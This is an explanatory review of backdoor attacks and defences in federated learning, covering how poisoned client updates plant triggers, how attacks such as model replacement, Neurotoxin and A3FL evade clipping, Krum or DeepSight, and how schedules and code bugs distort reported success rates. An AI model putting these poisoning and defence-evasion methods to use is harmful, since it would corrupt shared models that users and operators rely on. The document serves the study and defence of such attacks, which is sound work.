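# Reproducibility and generalisation of backdoor attack results in federated learning

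## How backdoor attacks in federated learning work and what a reported result contains

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners, which the field calls clients. Clients can be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only the resulting change to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The server combines these changes, called updates, into a new shared model and sends it out again. Brendan McMahan and colleagues coined the term in 2016, and the method soon reached consumer products. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" recogniser among the method's uses.

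The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check what they trained on. An attacker who controls a client can therefore plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Since 2018 researchers have published many such attacks and defences against them. Most papers report an attack's success as a single percentage, which means little without the details of the experiment.

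### One round of training

A round starts when the server chooses a set of clients $S_t$ and sends them the current parameters $w_t$. Client $k$, which holds $n_k$ training examples, makes a few passes over them and returns its update $\Delta_t^k$. The server then averages. The standard rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, use in a form equivalent to

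$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \sum_{k\in S_t} p_k\,\Delta_t^k, \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{N_t}$$

Here $N_t$ is the total number of examples held by the chosen clients. The sum is an average of their updates weighted by number of examples, so a client with 200 examples counts twice as much as a client with 100. The server's learning rate, $\eta$, sets how far the shared model moves in the direction of this average. Many papers on attacks instead give every update the same weight. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for backdoor attacks, also does this, because a malicious client then gains nothing by overstating how much data it has. Both versions are called FedAvg, so two papers can report the same baseline but have used different rules.

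Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-silo learning, among roughly 2 to 100 organisations that can all join every round, from cross-device learning, where the population can reach ten billion devices and the server picks between 50 and 5,000 for each round. A phone in a cross-device system will probably train only once for a given task, so a corrupt phone may get one chance to poison the model, whereas a corrupt hospital in a cross-silo system could do so every round. A common laboratory set-up falls between the two, with 100 simulated clients and ten drawn at random each round, so that each client trains about every tenth round. Experimenters usually also split the data unevenly among clients, using a Dirichlet distribution in which a smaller value of the parameter alpha gives more uneven shares.

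### Trigger, target label and success rate

Attackers might want a small image classifier to label pictures as birds on command. Suppose the classifier is trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as car, truck and bird. On the clients they control, the attackers add a patch of a few coloured pixels to some of the training images, relabel those images as "bird", and mix them with ordinary ones. The patch is the trigger and "bird" is the target label. If the attack works, the shared model still classifies ordinary photographs correctly but labels almost any image containing the patch as a bird.

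Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images, without the trigger, that the model classifies correctly. An attack that ruined it would soon attract attention. The attack success rate (ASR) measures the backdoor itself. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a review and re-test of one family of attacks, define it in effect as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D,\; y\neq y^*}\left[\,f_w(x\oplus g)=y^*\,\right]$$

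Here $x$ is a test image drawn from the clean test data $D$, $y$ is its true label, $y^*$ is the target label, $x\oplus g$ is the image with the trigger $g$ added, and $f_w$ is the model. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, of which 1,000 are birds. The experimenter puts the patch on the other 9,000, and if the model labels 7,200 of them "bird", the ASR is 80%.

The condition $y\neq y^*$ excludes real birds, because labelling them "bird" is not evidence of a backdoor. If they are included, a failed attack can still score about 10%. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) recorded that figure in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* for an attack they judged a complete failure.

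A trigger can also be something already in the scene, such as a car's green paint or a striped wall behind it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues mainly studied these semantic backdoors, which don't require anyone to alter the image at test time. Test images for them are scarce. For each car backdoor, they held out three photographs and measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions. A success rate near 100% on those versions reflects far less variety than the same rate for a patch tested on 9,000 different images.

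### The attacks that recur

Plain data poisoning works poorly under FedAvg because honest updates outweigh the poisoned one and later rounds erase its effect. In model replacement, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced, the attacker trains a backdoored model and scales up its difference from the shared model by about as much as the averaging will shrink it. Near the end of training, the honest updates almost cancel out, so the new shared model is close to the attacker's. Their CIFAR-10 experiment had 100 clients, with ten per round, and only the attacker held training images with the backdoor feature. A single poisoned update immediately raised accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100%. Backdoor accuracy then declined gradually, while accuracy on the main task did not suffer.

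*DBA* (distributed backdoor attack; Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) splits the trigger into pieces and gives each malicious client one piece to train on. No client trains on the complete trigger, but the test images contain all of it. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack success rate was still 89% fifty rounds after a one-off attack, compared with 21% for a single attacker with the complete trigger. Lian and colleagues attribute most of this reported advantage to the extra attackers.

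*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) introduces edge-case attacks, which use inputs that are rare in everyone's data. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, the attackers label photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as "truck". Few honest clients have similar images, so few honest updates counteract the backdoor.

Neurotoxin and Chameleon aim for persistence, meaning that the backdoor survives after the last malicious update. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, observe that honest training changes a small share of the parameters far more than the rest. Their attacker uses the previous round to guess which parameters those are and keeps the backdoor out of them, because honest clients would soon overwrite it there. In next-word prediction on Reddit posts, accuracy on the backdoor task stayed above 50% for 67 rounds, compared with 11 for the ordinary attack.

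In *Chameleon*, Dai and Li (2023) focus on the images rather than the parameters. If a backdoor makes the model classify green cars as birds, training on honest clients' pictures of other cars tends to erase it, while training on their pictures of birds helps preserve it. The attacker therefore trains the model to represent the poisoned images as close to birds and as far from other cars as possible. The backdoors lasted 1.2 to 4 times as long as those of earlier attacks.

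A3FL and IBA use optimised triggers, which the attacker computes against the current model. In *A3FL*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) object that earlier attacks either fixed the trigger in advance or tuned it only to the attacker's local model, and they design theirs to account for global training. In *IBA*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) train a second network to generate a faint noise pattern for each image, and they cap the change to any pixel so that people will not notice the pattern.

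Such triggers make ASR harder to interpret. Dao and colleagues observed success rates of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attacker had poisoned anything. A pattern built to fool a classifier can do so without a backdoor, so the poisoning may not account for all of the final ASR.

### The main families of defence

Robust aggregation replaces the average in FedAvg with a rule that limits how far a few outlying updates can shift the result. The median rule takes the middle client value for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Krum compares whole models and keeps only the client model closest to a set fraction of the others, while Multi-Krum keeps several.

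Clipping limits how much any client can contribute. The server sets a bound $M$ and shrinks any update whose length exceeds it:

$$\Delta \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\Delta}{\max(1,\ \lVert\Delta\rVert_2/M)}$$

This removes most of the effect of an enlarged model-replacement update. Many servers in these experiments also add a little random noise, a technique borrowed from differential privacy, which uses noise to hide any one person's contribution. The amount of noise is too small to give reasonable privacy, so the method is called "weak differential privacy".

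Anomaly detection tries to find and remove malicious updates before the server averages them. FLAME clusters the updates to identify suspicious ones, then applies a further step against any poison that remains. DeepSight also clusters updates and filters them accordingly. These detectors, like Krum, need to inspect individual updates. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined result to the server, prevents this inspection, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued in 2018 that it ruled out such defences.

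### The dispute of 2019 and 2020

Sun and colleagues doubted that the early attacks would work as well under realistic conditions. They used EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 3,383 people with about 100 images each, so the data differed naturally between clients, and they sampled 30 clients a round. The attack aimed to make the model classify 7s by selected writers as 1s. Unlike in the 2018 experiments, honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted digits.

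In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the attack's success depended largely on the number of attackers, and it fell when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious. Most honest updates had a length below 2, and clipping updates to a maximum length of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, even though the attackers knew the bound and trained to stay within it. A bound of 5 was too loose by itself, but adding a little noise helped. Sun and colleagues limited their conclusion to known attacks and thought that better ones might exist.

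Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the network, a model vulnerable to adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that make it err) is also vulnerable to backdoors. They then tested edge-case attacks on five tasks, from classifying CIFAR-10 photographs to next-word prediction with 80,000 Reddit users. On three of the tasks they added defences: clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, weak differential privacy and RFA, a rule that uses a geometric median. With one malicious update every ten rounds, attackers who kept their model within a carefully tuned distance of the shared one got past all five defences. Krum sometimes helped the attack, because it could select the poisoned model and discard the honest ones. It also never selected honest clients that held correctly labelled pictures of the planes used in the attack, so its protection disadvantaged people with unusual data.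 Wang and colleagues found that adding noise could suppress the backdoor but also reduced ordinary accuracy, and they did not claim that their attack beats every possible defence.

The two papers disagree on less than their titles suggest. In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, only the attacker holds the rare examples. When they gave some of those examples, correctly labelled, to honest clients, the attack weakened on all five tasks, as expected from the 2019 results, though it was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of them. They showed convincingly that clipping is not a general defence, but they did not show that it fails in the case Sun and colleagues had tested, where honest clients can correct the error.

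### What it means for a result to hold up

Reproduction means getting the same result from the same code. Replication means getting it from a new implementation, and generalisation means the result holds under new conditions, attacks or data. Success in one sense does not guarantee the others. A reproduction repeats any mistake in the code, so it can confirm an inflated result. For example, Dao and colleagues found an error in the official A3FL implementation, and the attack was significantly weaker after they fixed it.

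The clipping defence worked again when the EMNIST experiment was repeated, but it gave less protection on text tasks than that result would suggest. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) report both findings in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*. On EMNIST, accuracy on the backdoor task reached about 88% after 300 rounds without a defence. Clipping with a bound of 5 and weak noise cut it to 16% and barely affected accuracy on the main task. Backdoor accuracy was still about 35% on Sentiment140 tweets with clipping and noise, and between 60% and 70% on Reddit comments with clipping alone. The bounds were looser on the text tasks, so the comparison is rough.

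### The choices behind one figure

An attack's reported success rate can depend heavily on the set-up. For IBA against Krum on CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues reported 27.07%, and Dao and colleagues reported 100%.

| Choice | Nguyen and colleagues | Dao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The inventors' own implementation | A common framework for many attacks and defences |
| Participation | One malicious client, every tenth round | 10% of 100 clients, drawn at random over 300 rounds |
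| Attackers' data | One client's local data | Different data for each malicious client |
| Measure | "Backdoor accuracy" | Mean ASR over the last 30 rounds of the attack |
| Defence | Krum | Krum, after a warm-up without attacks |
| Data type | Colour photographs, alpha 0.5 | Colour photographs, alpha 0.5 |
| Result | 27.07% | 100% |

Participation is the most obvious possible explanation for the gap. In Dao and colleagues' set-up, an average round contains one malicious client, which makes poisoned updates about ten times as frequent. The starting point may also matter. Nguyen and colleagues attribute Krum's relative success to the server adopting a single client's model each round, which changes the shared model abruptly and makes it hard for the trigger generator to adapt. Dao and colleagues attacked a model that had already converged, which may have changed less between rounds. Because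 the set-ups differ in so many ways, the comparison cannot show which difference explains the gap.

The measure probably plays a small part. Nguyen and colleagues report a backdoor accuracy of 9.52% for an unattacked CIFAR-10 model and 0.56% for one trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. These values are close to one in ten and one in 200, the share of images in a single class, which suggests that images of the target class were included in the count. Results can also differ between versions of the same attack. When Nguyen and colleagues combined IBA with a limit on the poisoned model's distance from the shared one, the result rose from 27.07% to 50.33%, and adding model replacement raised it to 65.98%.

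The two teams agree on only one row, the type of data, and changing it can change a result just as much. With plain FedAvg and no defence, Dao and colleagues measured a mean ASR for A3FL of 96.9% on CIFAR-10 and 60.1% on FEMNIST, a dataset of greyscale handwriting images.

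## How often attackers take part and what data they hold

A malicious client can change the shared model only in rounds when the server selects it. Deployed servers usually select clients at random, but an experimenter can place attackers in whichever rounds suit the test. Because of this choice, poisoned updates were about ten times as frequent in one of the two experiments on IBA and Krum as in the other. Papers also differ in whether the attackers train on the same data and in how far the server moves the model each round, both of which affect how long a backdoor lasts.

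### Four schedules

In a single-shot attack, each attacker poisons only one round, usually with an enlarged update. In a fixed-frequency attack, one attacker appears every $f$ rounds. A multi-shot attack runs throughout a set stretch of rounds called the attack window. With forced participation, the experimenter puts every attacker into every round of the window. With random participation, the server selects attackers the same way it selects other clients, and an attacker poisons whenever it is selected.

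The schedule largely determines how much poison the model receives. If 4 of 100 clients are malicious and the server selects 10 clients a round over a 200-round window, the server receives 2,000 updates in all.

| Schedule | Poisoned updates | Share of all updates | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot, each attacker once | 4 | 0.2% | Bagdasaryan and colleagues; Xie and colleagues (DBA) |
| Fixed frequency, every tenth round | 20 | 1% | Sun and colleagues; Wang and colleagues; Nguyen and colleagues (IBA) |
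| Random multi-shot | 80 on average | 4% | Dao and colleagues; Lian and colleagues |
| Forced multi-shot | 800 | 40% | Xie and colleagues (DBA) |

Forced participation gives the same four attackers ten times as many chances to submit updates as random participation does. These counts alone do not measure an attack's strength, because one enlarged update can outweigh many ordinary ones.

Papers don't always label the same attack in the same way. Dao and colleagues list Neurotoxin among the attacks in which every attacker joins every round of the window. Zhang and colleagues, who designed Neurotoxin, describe it as a "few-shot", fixed-frequency attack, in which exactly one malicious device takes part in each attacked round and there are at least 40 such rounds. They estimate that their weakest attacker poisons about 0.2% of the system, because it sends 40 of the 22,000 updates that the server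 receives over 2,200 rounds of training on Reddit posts.

During the attacked rounds, however, that attacker supplies one update in ten. To average one update per round under random sampling, it would need to control about 800 of the 8,000 simulated devices. With about 15 devices, it could still expect to supply 40 updates over the full training run, but only about one every 55 rounds, which would give honest clients long gaps in which to erase the backdoor.

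### What random sampling delivers

If $A$ of $N$ clients are malicious and the server draws $K$ clients at random, the number of attackers $X$ in a round follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

$$\Pr[X=j]=\frac{\binom{A}{j}\binom{N-A}{K-j}}{\binom{N}{K}},\qquad \mathbb{E}[X]=\frac{KA}{N}$$

If 4 of 100 clients are attackers and ten clients are drawn per round, a round includes 0.4 attackers on average. About 65% of rounds contain no attacker, 30% contain one and 4.6% contain two. All four appear together about once in 18,700 rounds. A training run of 2,000 rounds would most likely never include all four together, whereas forced participation puts them together in every round.

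Dao and colleagues attribute DBA's weakness under random sampling to the timing of the poisoned updates, because the attackers no longer act together. But forcing attackers into the same rounds usually also increases the total number of poisoned updates. Lian and colleagues kept the average number constant in their experiments. Their four attackers were either sampled at random during a 200-round window or included in every round of a 20-round window, and both setups produce 80 poisoned updates on average.

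In 2019, Sun and colleagues compared random and fixed schedules of attacker participation on handwritten digits, with 30 clients per round. To keep the average frequency of attackers the same, they compared one attacker in every round with random sampling when 3.3% of clients were malicious, and one attacker every ten rounds with random sampling at 0.33%. Attacks worked about equally well under both schedules, with a slight advantage for the fixed one.

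The sampling formula suggests why. When two attackers were sampled in the same round, they split one update, so the second added nothing. With an average of one attacker per round, more than a third of rounds have no attacker under random sampling, while the fixed schedule puts one in every round. For attackers who all plant the same backdoor, average frequency seems to matter more than exact timing, at least for model replacement on this dataset. DBA is a harder case because each attacker contributes a different piece of the trigger.

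Readers often cannot work out from a published paper how many poisoned updates the server received. Lian and colleagues coded nineteen studies of attacks by several cooperating clients and found that most report how many clients are malicious but not how many of those the server selected. Of fifteen peer-reviewed papers they checked that use DBA as a baseline, four omit the number of clients running the attack, and eight do not specify whether participation was forced or random. With four attackers among 100 clients, not knowing whether participation was forced or random leaves a tenfold uncertainty about the number of poisoned updates.

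### Data, weights and the number of attackers

Dao and colleagues list many other settings that vary between papers, including the Dirichlet parameter alpha. It was 0.2 for BackdoorIndicator, a detection method; 0.5 for DBA, IBA and the edge-case attack; and 0.9 for model replacement, A3FL and 3DFed, an attack built to evade several defences. Honest updates differ from one another far more at 0.2 than at 0.9, which makes a malicious update harder for a defence to pick out.

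The number of attackers varies too. In Lian and colleagues' survey, attackers control 5 of 50 clients in one attack and 20% of clients in two others, while one variant of DBA needs 14 attackers where the original used four. Attackers' training settings also differ. For a pixel patch on CIFAR-10, Bagdasaryan and colleagues put the trigger on 5 images in each batch of 64, while Dao and colleagues put it on 20. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attackers made six passes over their data at a learning rate of 0.05, whereas honest clients made two at 0.1.

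Even the FedAvg baseline differs. The edge-case and IBA papers weight updates by the number of examples, and the papers on model replacement, DBA and 3DFed weight all clients equally. This matters most for an attacker who tries to replace the model. Under the weighted rule, Sun and colleagues' attacker must enlarge its update by a factor of

$$\beta=\frac{N_t}{\eta\, n_k}$$

where $N_t$ is the number of examples held by all the selected clients and $n_k$ is the attacker's own number. With a server learning rate of 1 and 5,000 examples in the round, an attacker who holds 500 needs a factor of 10, and one who holds 100 needs a factor of 50. With equal weights and ten clients, the factor is always 10. Clipping makes the difference more important. If the server allows a maximum length of 3, the first attacker can train a change of length 0.3 before enlarging it, while the second has only 0.06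 to work with.

Papers rarely discuss whether the malicious clients hold the same data. In the original work on model replacement, Neurotoxin and Chameleon, all attackers shared one dataset. Dao and colleagues used a fixed patch on CIFAR-10 to compare this arrangement with one in which each attacker had its own data. Neurotoxin and Chameleon, the two attacks designed for persistence, did better when the attackers shared data.

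Dao and colleagues attribute the difference to attackers with different data pulling the model in different directions. In Chameleon, each attacker learns somewhat different features for the poisoned images, and in Neurotoxin, each avoids a different set of parameters. When the server averages their updates, the backdoor spreads over more of the model, including parameters that honest clients use, so honest training overwrites it sooner.

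This account fits Chameleon better than Neurotoxin. The published Neurotoxin algorithm uses the previous round's shared update to choose which parameters to avoid, so all attackers in a round avoid the same ones. The sets could differ only if an implementation computed them from local data or if the attackers acted in different rounds. Even with identical sets, the attackers' poisoned updates would differ, and that may be enough to produce the effect.

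Dao and colleagues gave the attackers separate data in their main experiments, which is not obviously more realistic than giving them the same data. Their attackers can already exchange triggers and model updates, so they could presumably share a dataset too. Separate data better suits an attacker who can only tamper with the data each device has collected.

### The server's learning rate

The server's learning rate, $\eta$, scales the average of the updates before the server applies it, so a rate of 0.1 moves the model a tenth as far as a rate of 1. Dao and colleagues varied the rate for a fixed-patch attack on FedAvg. A higher rate raised the attack success rate during the attack window because recent poisoned updates counted for more. It also made the backdoor fade faster once the attack stopped, because honest updates counted for more too. At 0.1 the backdoor took longer to form and to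 disappear.

As a simplified example, suppose each honest average, applied in full, would cancel whatever remains of the backdoor. After $r$ honest rounds at a rate of $\eta$, a share $(1-\eta)^r$ of the backdoor is left. After ten rounds, 35% is left at a rate of 0.1 and 0.1% at a rate of 0.5. Real training is not this regular, but two papers that use different rates could report very different persistence for the same attack.

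Dao and colleagues recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise. In their comparison of defences, they used 0.1 for every defence that has such a rate. That treats those defences alike, but it also favours backdoors that last.

The same number can also mean different things. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write the server's step, in the notation used here, as

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{k\in S_t}\Delta_t^k$$

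where $n$ counts all clients, not just those selected. With 100 clients, ten selected per round and $\eta=1$, their CIFAR-10 server moved only a tenth of the way to the average. Their value of 1 therefore equals 0.1 in Dao and colleagues' formula. On Reddit they set $\eta$ to 800 with about 83,000 clients and 100 selected per round, which amounts to nearly the full average. A replication that copied the number 1 without the formula would move the CIFAR-10 model ten times as far each round, and the backdoor would probably fade sooner than in the original.

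### Idealised and practical settings

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue that such choices have made poisoning look more dangerous than it is. Their test framework, TFLlib, restricts the attacker more. Between 1% and 10% of clients are malicious, the server selects clients at random, and attackers cannot see honest clients' updates or enlarge their own. TFLlib uses FedAvg without added defences because most of the commercial platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed do the same.

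The image experiments used ResNet-18, a common image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST for 2,000 rounds, with ten of the 100 clients selected per round. They tested six attacks: model replacement, DBA, the edge-case attack, Neurotoxin, A3FL and CerP, in which attackers coordinate their updates. Each attack ran in an ideal and a practical setting. In the ideal setting, all clients have data of the same make-up, equal computing power and reliable connections. In the practical setting, alpha is 0.9, slower devices train for fewer passes, and some updates never reach the server. FEMNIST keeps its natural division by writer in both settings.

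In the ideal setting, several attacks came close to complete success on many datasets, and their success changed fairly smoothly with the share of malicious clients. In the practical setting, success depended much more on the attack and the dataset, and adding malicious clients did not always increase it. Success on the image datasets could also fluctuate widely late in training, for which Chen and colleagues cite curves from both settings. They conclude that idealised tests substantially overstate the risk.

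The image results support a weaker conclusion, that success became less uniform across attacks and datasets in the practical setting. They are less clear evidence that the threat became small. Several attacks still reached high success rates on CIFAR-10 in that setting, and the gaps between the settings were clearest on tabular data. Chen and colleagues present the results as curves without a table of values, so it is hard to say how much the success rates fell.

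The cause of the gap is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues attribute it partly to attackers not joining every round, but they define the two settings as differing only in how clients' data, devices and connections vary. They report selecting both honest and malicious clients at random across attacks. Their comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of participation.

The criticised papers made generous assumptions about attackers, but they did not assume that every client's data had the same make-up, so the ideal setting does not closely match them either. The model replacement and A3FL papers had already used the practical setting's alpha of 0.9, which splits the data more evenly than the 0.5 in the DBA and IBA papers.

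Chen and colleagues support their objection to fixed schedules with two calculations. In the first, the server selects 10% of clients each round, and they put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at $0.1^5$, or 0.001%. This is the chance that one particular client is selected in five given consecutive rounds, so it is right for an attacker with a single client, the bottom of the range Chen and colleagues consider. An attacker at the top of the range controls ten of 100 clients and does not need the same one to be selected each time. At least one of the ten is selected in 67% of rounds, and in each of five given consecutive rounds about 13% of the time. On average, this attacker would complete a first run of five after about 20 rounds.

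The second calculation finds how many of 100 clients an attacker must control to have a 99% chance that at least four are among the ten selected. Chen and colleagues get 71 by treating the ten draws as independent. The server cannot pick the same client twice in a round, so the exact answer is 69. This correction barely affects their objection to experiments that guarantee four attackers in every round, which is fair. The objection is weaker against attacks that need only one attacker.

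### Production systems and the worst case

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) made a similar case earlier in *Back to the Drawing Board*, based on the conditions of large deployed systems. They noted that work on untargeted poisoning, which tries to lower a model's overall accuracy, commonly assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. At their estimate of $25 a device, buying that many would cost more than $6 billion.

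"Back to the Drawing Board" (Shejwalkar et al., 2022) puts the practical maximum at 0.1% of clients for attackers who can only tamper with data, and at 0.01% for those who break into a device and can send any update they like. For Gboard, 0.01% is still 100,000 phones, which would cost about $2.5 million to buy.

At these levels, the untargeted attacks did little damage when the server clipped updates. Even with 1% of clients malicious, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings. The results for plain averaging are less clear. With 0.01% of clients sending manipulated updates, accuracy on FEMNIST fell from 83.4% to 73.4% according to the paper's introduction, but by only about two points according to its results section.

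Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness to sampling, because in many rounds the server selects no malicious clients. If 0.01% of all clients are malicious and the server selects 50 per round, an attacker appears in about one round in 200. But they note that production systems may select up to 5,000 clients per round, and an attacker would then appear in about 39% of rounds. In their tests, larger rounds made manipulated updates more effective against plain averaging but made no noticeable difference to the other attacks.

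Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test backdoors, and their result may not apply to them. An untargeted attacker has to keep accuracy low on ordinary inputs while honest clients keep training on them. A backdoor attacker only has to teach the model one narrow behaviour, which training on honest clients' data may never correct, so a few well-timed updates could be enough to implant it.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues' repeated attacks give some evidence that a very small share of malicious clients can matter. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with 1% of clients did as well as plain data poisoning with 20%. In word prediction, it reached 50% mean backdoor accuracy with 0.01% of clients, which is Shejwalkar and colleagues' ceiling. That was eight clients among some 80,000, and random sampling would select one of them about once in a hundred rounds. The server used no defence in these tests, so they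 don't show whether clipping would stop such an attack.

Shi, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems*, also assume just one malicious client. Their attack places the backdoor in neurons that training rarely changes. It succeeded more than 90% of the time in disease detection and face recognition, and it worked on four existing software platforms: TensorFlow Federated, PySyft, FATE and PaddleFL. These results do not show how often a server with millions of clients would select the attacker.

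Researchers still have good reason to test attackers who are stronger than any real one is likely to be. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that a security flaw is dangerous even if attackers can exploit it only some of the time. Sun and colleagues deliberately favoured the attacker, who knew the clipping bound and attacked on a fixed schedule, which makes their finding that a tight bound worked more convincing. Shejwalkar and colleagues accept that earlier researchers mostly chose extreme settings for worst-case analysis, but object to applying the conclusions to production systems.

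A defence that stops an unrealistically strong attacker in a test will probably stop a weaker one of the same kind. But an attack that succeeds only with guaranteed participation provides little evidence about the risk to a deployed system.

It can also be hard to tell which schedule is the worst case. Dao and colleagues tested a fixed patch on CIFAR-10 with attackers either taking part at random throughout a 300-round window or all acting in a single round with enlarged updates. The figures are mean attack success rates.

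| Server rule | Random multi-shot | Single-shot, enlarged |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |

Clipping and the trimmed mean stopped the enlarged updates, which stand out from honest ones, but not the smaller updates that arrived over many rounds. Krum stopped the smaller updates but not the enlarged ones, because it selects updates that lie close to others, and the enlarged updates were close to each other though far from the honest ones. The schedule and the size of the updates changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. But the schedule with more poisoned updates was not always harder to defend against, since a single round of attack did far more damage than 300 rounds when the defence was Krum.

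## Errors and undocumented choices in attack and defence code

A paper can describe its schedule, data and learning rates correctly and still report a wrong number if its code doesn't do what the paper describes. Dao and colleagues reviewed the official code of several attacks and found what they call semantic bugs, which don't crash a program but make it compute the wrong thing. They concluded that these bugs "artificially inflate" reported performance, and they repeat this claim in the abstract listed for the ICLR 2026 conference. However, four of the problems would not all distort results in the same way.

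| Problem | Likely effect on the reported result |
|---|---|
| Attack code adds the trigger after normalising the image | Too high if the trigger has values no image can contain, too low if it comes out fainter than intended |
| A3FL's code limits its trigger to the wrong range | Too high, if the charge is right |
| 3DFed's version of the DeepSight defence calculates distances wrongly | Probably too high for the attack and too low for the defence |
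| Neurotoxin's code uses the same data for poison training and testing | Too high |

Corrected results are reported less often than the errors. Dao and colleagues report that A3FL became significantly weaker after their fix. Their results for Neurotoxin and DeepSight come from their own framework with different settings, and their DeepSight tests do not include 3DFed, so these results can't replace the figures in the original papers. Measuring the effect of a bug by itself would require rerunning the original code with the original settings and changing only the faulty lines.

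### Triggers brighter than white

An ordinary image file stores each colour of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Code usually divides this by 255, so that 0 is black and 1 is white, and then standardises the result by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, a pixel $p$ becomes

$$v=\frac{p-0.5}{0.25},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=0.5+0.25\,v$$

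Black is now −2, mid-grey is 0 and white is 2.

Suppose the trigger is a white patch, and the code standardises pixel values using a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. If the code adds the patch before standardising, it writes a 1, which correctly becomes 2. If it adds the patch afterwards but still writes a 1, the pixel is 0.75 on the original scale, a light grey. The trigger is then fainter than the paper describes, which would probably make the backdoor harder to learn and so understate the attack's effectiveness.

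If the code writes a value of 3, the pixel's brightness is 1.25, which is brighter than white and impossible in an image file. This can easily happen when code adds a pattern to the existing pixels instead of replacing them. For example, adding a pattern of strength 1.5 to a bright piece of sky at 1.5 gives 3.

In a simulation, a model can train on trigger pixel values that no real image could contain. It may learn them unusually well, because honest clients' images never include them, so honest training does little to erase their association with the target label. The ASR then applies only to an attacker who can feed numbers straight into the model. Someone who uploads a photograph or holds a sticker in front of a camera couldn't produce the trigger.

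Researchers can test for this by saving the triggered test images as ordinary image files, reloading them and measuring the attack success rate (ASR) again. Saving clips the impossible value of 3 to the maximum of 2. If the ASR falls sharply, much of it depended on values that no real image contains. The saved files also reveal the opposite mistake, where a patch meant to be white is grey.

### The disputed range in A3FL

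The permitted range matters more for A3FL than for a fixed patch because A3FL optimises its trigger. Zhang and colleagues designed A3FL to find a trigger that survives even if the shared model is trained to unlearn it, and the optimiser will use any value the code allows, including impossible ones if they help.

Dao and colleagues' objection rests on the claim that normalised inputs must lie between 0 and 1. That is true if "normalised" means divided by 255, but not if it means standardised. CIFAR-10's three colour channels have means of about 0.49, 0.48 and 0.45 and standard deviations of about 0.25, 0.24 and 0.26. After standardising, real pixels run from about −2.0 to 2.1 in red and green and from −1.7 to 2.1 in blue. Whether a given range is a bug therefore depends on the form the image has when the code adds the trigger. With the round numbers from the earlier example, the possibilities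 are:

| Image when the code adds the trigger | Trigger limited to 0 to 1 | Trigger limited to −2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled to between 0 and 1 | All real shades | Also allows values darker than black and up to twice as bright as white |
| Standardised | Only mid-grey to light grey, a quarter of the real range | All real shades |

The criticism of A3FL's trigger range is correct if the code adds the trigger to images scaled to between 0 and 1 but lets it go outside those limits. If the code standardises the images first, limits of about −2 and 2 are reasonable, and changing them to 0 and 1 would remove three quarters of the range of pixel values a real attacker could use. The attack would probably weaken in either case, so the drop that Dao and colleagues saw after their fix does not show that the original range was wrong.

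Comparing the step in A3FL's code that prepares the images with the step that limits the trigger would show whether the alleged bug exists. Zhang and colleagues released their code with the paper, but they do not appear to have replied to the allegation. Until someone makes this comparison, it is safer to treat the bug as unconfirmed.

A range that suits CIFAR-10 can also be wrong for other data. MNIST images are mostly black, with a mean of about 0.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.31, so standardised pixels run from roughly −0.4 to 2.8. Limits of −2 and 2 would let trigger pixels go far below black but cap them at about three quarters of full brightness. Code can avoid this by calculating the limits from each dataset's mean and standard deviation.

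### A faulty defence and reused test data

3DFed's code includes an implementation of DeepSight to test the attack against. DeepSight clusters models using the distances between them, so an error in calculating those distances can group malicious models with honest ones and let them pass the filter. An attack might then seem to evade DeepSight when it has only evaded a faulty implementation.

An error in the defence code could work against the attack, for instance by isolating malicious models that a correct version would have missed. But the more common danger is probably a defence that fails too easily. Researchers who have designed an attack expect it to beat the defence, so they have little reason to look for a bug when the success rate is high.

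Poor detection alone does not prove that a defence's code is faulty. In Dao and colleagues' tests, DeepSight caught 93.7% of the malicious updates from a fixed-patch attack on FEMNIST but only 10.4% on CIFAR-10. A better check of the code is to reproduce a result from the defence's original paper before testing a new attack against the defence.

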